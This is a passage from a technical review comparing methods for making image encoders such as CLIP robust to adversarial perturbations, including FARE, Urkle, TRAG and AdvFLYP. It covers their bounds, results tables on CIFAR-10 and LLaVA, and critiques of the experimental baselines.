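The theory cannot explain these gains, because high worst-case information is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient. Taken literally, the objective would also hardly distinguish between most encoders, since an attacker can lower the information in a finite sample only by making different inputs have exactly the same features.

Training does improve the critic's score. To raise it, the encoder has to produce features that the critic, a second network, can match to the right attacked image in the batch. This is close to contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to recognise two versions of the same image among different images. Tschannen and colleagues found that, for clean images, such training can produce useful features even when the true mutual information cannot change.

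The standard encoder was not trained on attacked images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of worst-case information from that of adversarial training. A better baseline, which Zhu and colleagues did not include, would be an encoder with the same architecture, data and attack budget, trained adversarially with another label-free loss. One could then estimate I_min for both encoders with a newly trained critic and train a robust classifier on each. If worst-case information has an effect of its own, the encoder with more of it should support the more robust classifier.

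### A label-free term that bounds the downstream loss

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, start from an upper bound on the adversarial loss, so their theory can in principle guarantee robustness. Their encoder is random. For each image x it outputs a mean and a spread for every feature, and the classifier receives a sample z from the resulting Gaussian distribution p(z|x). If the classifier's loss always lies between 0 and M, then

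L_adv ≤ L + (M/√2) · √( E[ max KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x′) ) ] ),

where L is the expected loss on clean images and the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. The second term needs neither labels nor a classifier, so a developer can minimize it before anyone has chosen a task.

The proof treats an attack as a change in the distribution of the features. Such a change can raise the average of a quantity between 0 and M by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). Jensen's inequality then moves the average over images inside the square root.

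Nguyen and colleagues prefer the divergence to a penalty on Euclidean distance because rescaling the features also rescales the noise, which leaves the divergence unchanged. A constant encoder still makes the second term zero, but the clean loss in the first term is then large.

In practice the bound requires very stable features. If every feature has the same spread σ before and after the attack, and the attack moves the mean by a distance d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²) and the loss can rise by at most M · d/(2σ). With M = 6 and a clean loss of 0.1, d must be at most σ/30 to guarantee an adversarial loss of at most 0.2. Since a misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, this would limit the adversarial risk to 29%.

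A smaller M would help, but cross-entropy has no upper limit unless one is imposed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every class a probability of at least e^−M, which limits the loss to M. With M = 3 and ten classes, this caps the classifier's confidence at 55%, so the clean loss is never below 0.59. A guarantee would also require replacing the PGD estimate with a certified limit, as with Nern and colleagues' bound.

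### Results with the divergence penalty

For the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues added the divergence to SimCLR, a contrastive method, and called the penalty Urkle. They compared it with RoCL, which attacks the contrastive loss directly. They trained the final classifier without attacks in both cases. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where all the adversarial methods used ε = 8/255 during training. In the last two columns, only 1,000 images had labels.

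| Method | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Clean, 1,000 labels | ε = 8/255, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 82.2% | 0.6% |
| RoCL | 83.7% | 40.3% | 9.6% | 76.5% | 34.4% |
| SimCLR with Urkle | 82.3% | 42.6% | 14.3% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.6% | 44.5% | 14.5% | 50.0% | 15.3% |

Supervised adversarial training was slightly more robust than the label-free encoder when both had all the labels, but the label-free encoder was much more robust with 1,000 labels because it could still learn from all the unlabelled images. Urkle also beat RoCL on CIFAR-100, by 24.8% to 22.0% at the training budget, and on ImageNet with ε = 2/255, by 25.7% to 23.2%.

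RoCL also trains an encoder on attacked images without labels, so it is the kind of baseline that Zhu and colleagues lacked. The advantage over RoCL at the training budget was only two to three percentage points, so adversarial training in general accounts for most of the robustness. Even this difference may not come from the divergence penalty, because the full objective also includes the attacked images in the contrastive loss as extra versions of the image to recognise, and the noise in the features is another difference from RoCL.

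Nguyen and colleagues don't report a run that would isolate the effect of the penalty by keeping the noisy encoder, the attacked images and the contrastive loss but setting the weight of the divergence to zero. They also report accuracies but not the size of the divergence, so readers can't check whether their bound was close to informative. Their MNIST experiment isolates the penalty somewhat better because the divergence was the only term that used attacked images. An autoencoder with the penalty reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 96.6% for one that penalized changes in the reconstructed image. Both were close to the 98.5% reached by supervised adversarial training, which leaves little room for a difference.

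### Keeping attacked features near the original ones

Developers rarely train a large encoder from scratch, and many vision-language models rely on the same few encoders. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore fine-tune CLIP so that existing models can use the new version without retraining. Let g₀ be the original encoder and g the new one. Their method, FARE, minimizes the average of

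max ‖g(x′) − g₀(x)‖²,

where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. This is the adversarial sensitivity score with two changes: it squares the distance, and it measures movement from the original clean features. A constant encoder would have a high loss, and so would one that shrank its features.

A low loss also limits how far an attack can move the new encoder's features from g(x). Since x itself lies within the budget, g(x) is at most as far from g₀(x) as the worst attacked features are. By the triangle inequality, an attack can then move the new features by at most twice the distance from g₀(x) to the worst attacked features. The margin condition applies directly to a linear probe fitted to the original features. If the worst attacked features stay closer to g₀(x) than the smallest margin ratio, the probe gives the attacked image the same label it gave the clean image with the original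 encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar result for the cosine similarity between an image and a caption. If the image's features move by d, the similarity changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the original features. For features of length 10, a movement of 1 changes the similarity by at most 0.2. They state this for clean images, to show that the new encoder preserves CLIP's behaviour, but the proof also works for attacked images.

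They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two passes through the data, with ten PGD steps per batch. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains CLIP to match attacked ImageNet images with their class names. They then put each encoder into the multimodal model LLaVA and left the rest of the model unchanged. The number after each method in the table is its training budget in units of 1/255. Caption quality is a CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The last two columns give CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets that it was not fine-tuned on.

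| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Classification, clean | Classification, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

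FARE kept much more of CLIP's clean performance than TeCoA, but still lost 6 or 12 points of classification accuracy, depending on the perturbation budget. The drop was far larger on some tasks. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with the encoder trained at 4/255.

FARE also stopped a more dangerous kind of attack, in which the attacker makes the model produce a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With 10,000 steps at 4/255, this attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against LLaVA with the original encoder, and in none of the 150 against LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

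FARE's loss limits how far a single output vector can move, the one CLIP uses to compare images with captions. LLaVA uses many vectors from the layer before. Schlarmann and colleagues found in early experiments that including more vectors in the loss did not help, so robustness evidently spreads to features outside the loss. This is an empirical benefit of adversarial training that a bound on the final vector does not guarantee.

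### Multimodal models under stronger attacks

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested LLaVA with several encoders at a budget of 8/255, twice that used to train the robust encoders. The attack combined several runs of Auto-PGD and used several correct captions or answers as targets. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets.

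| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE's captioning score was 39.0 under a single run of Auto-PGD at the same budget, so the stronger attack removed two thirds of its apparent robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L did much better. It is the same size as the FARE encoder, but its developers used attacked images throughout pretraining on a web-scale set of captioned images. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to use its features.

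Malik and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that staying close to CLIP's original features puts a hard limit on robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L was free of that constraint, but it also had far more adversarial training than FARE's two passes through ImageNet. The ViT-B/16 encoder was also free of the constraint and did worse than FARE, though it is a smaller network. A direct test would continue FARE's training on the same web-scale data, with and without the penalty on distance from the original features.

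Adversarial training helps the rest of the model only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA adversarially on top of ordinary CLIP, its clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it scored zero under the strong attack. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training helped only if they left the encoder unchanged. Updating the encoder too lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Fine-tuning similarly removed the robustness of one of Nern and colleagues' encoders.

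### Weighting the directions of movement

Other successors keep FARE's basic approach but change what it protects. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends robust fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions to guide the image encoder's fine-tuning.

All distance-based definitions treat every direction of movement alike, a weakness that Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) address in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. An alternative is to match the original model's predictions over a list of captions. Cui and colleagues show that, for small movements, this penalizes movement along the difference between each pair of captions, weighted by the product of their predicted probabilities. If CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, "dog" 0.09 and "lorry" 0.01, the weight is 0.081 for cat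 against dog but 0.0009 for dog against lorry. Distinctions that the captions do not mention may get no protection.

Their own method, TRAG, slightly varies the words of known captions and measures how much the text features change in each direction. It then penalizes movement in each direction in proportion to that change. They prove that this allocation minimizes the average worst-case change in similarity for a fixed total penalty.

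At 2/255, TRAG averaged 59.6% accuracy on clean images and 35.1% under attack over 16 datasets, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE. At 4/255, the figures were 54.6% and 22.2% for TRAG, and 47.7% and 17.9% for FARE. Some of this advantage comes from labels, which TRAG used in fine-tuning and FARE did not. At 2/255, ImageNet, which both models were fine-tuned on, accounts for about a third of the clean gain and a fifth of the robust gain.

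### Removing the distance penalty

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, come closest to separating the effect of a feature-distance penalty from that of adversarial training in general. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's contrastive training on attacked versions of a million captioned web images. They add two penalties, separately and together. The first limits how far the encoder's features for an attacked image can move from its features for the clean image and from the original CLIP's features for the same attacked image. The second does the same for predictions.

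The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets. The attack is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four methods, with ε = 1/255.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with the feature penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP with the prediction penalty | 53.9% | 37.4% |
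| AdvFLYP with both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The feature penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by less than 0.1. Adversarial training produced the robustness here, while the penalty preserved what CLIP had learned in pretraining. Schlarmann and colleagues' results fit this reading. At a training budget of 4/255, FARE and TeCoA were almost equally robust on new datasets, and FARE's main advantage was its clean accuracy.

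FARE did much worse than TeCoA in this comparison. Xing and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP and only two attack steps in training, compared with ten for Schlarmann and colleagues. FARE lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that such weak attacks changed the encoder very little. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the loss.

Robustness scores can depend heavily on the attack used. TGA-ZSR, which matches the original model's attention maps, scored 37.9% under ten steps of PGD, better than every other method except AdvFLYP with both penalties, but almost zero under AutoAttack. Larger perturbations remain difficult for all these encoders. AdvFLYP with both penalties scored 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255, although it was trained only at 1/255.

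The ablation is still an imperfect test of FARE's objective, because Xing and colleagues chose perturbations to raise the contrastive loss, whereas FARE uses perturbations that move the features as far as possible. A full test would compare both kinds of perturbation, each with and without the distance penalty, using the same data and number of steps. If limiting feature movement matters in itself, the penalty should improve robust accuracy with both kinds of perturbation.
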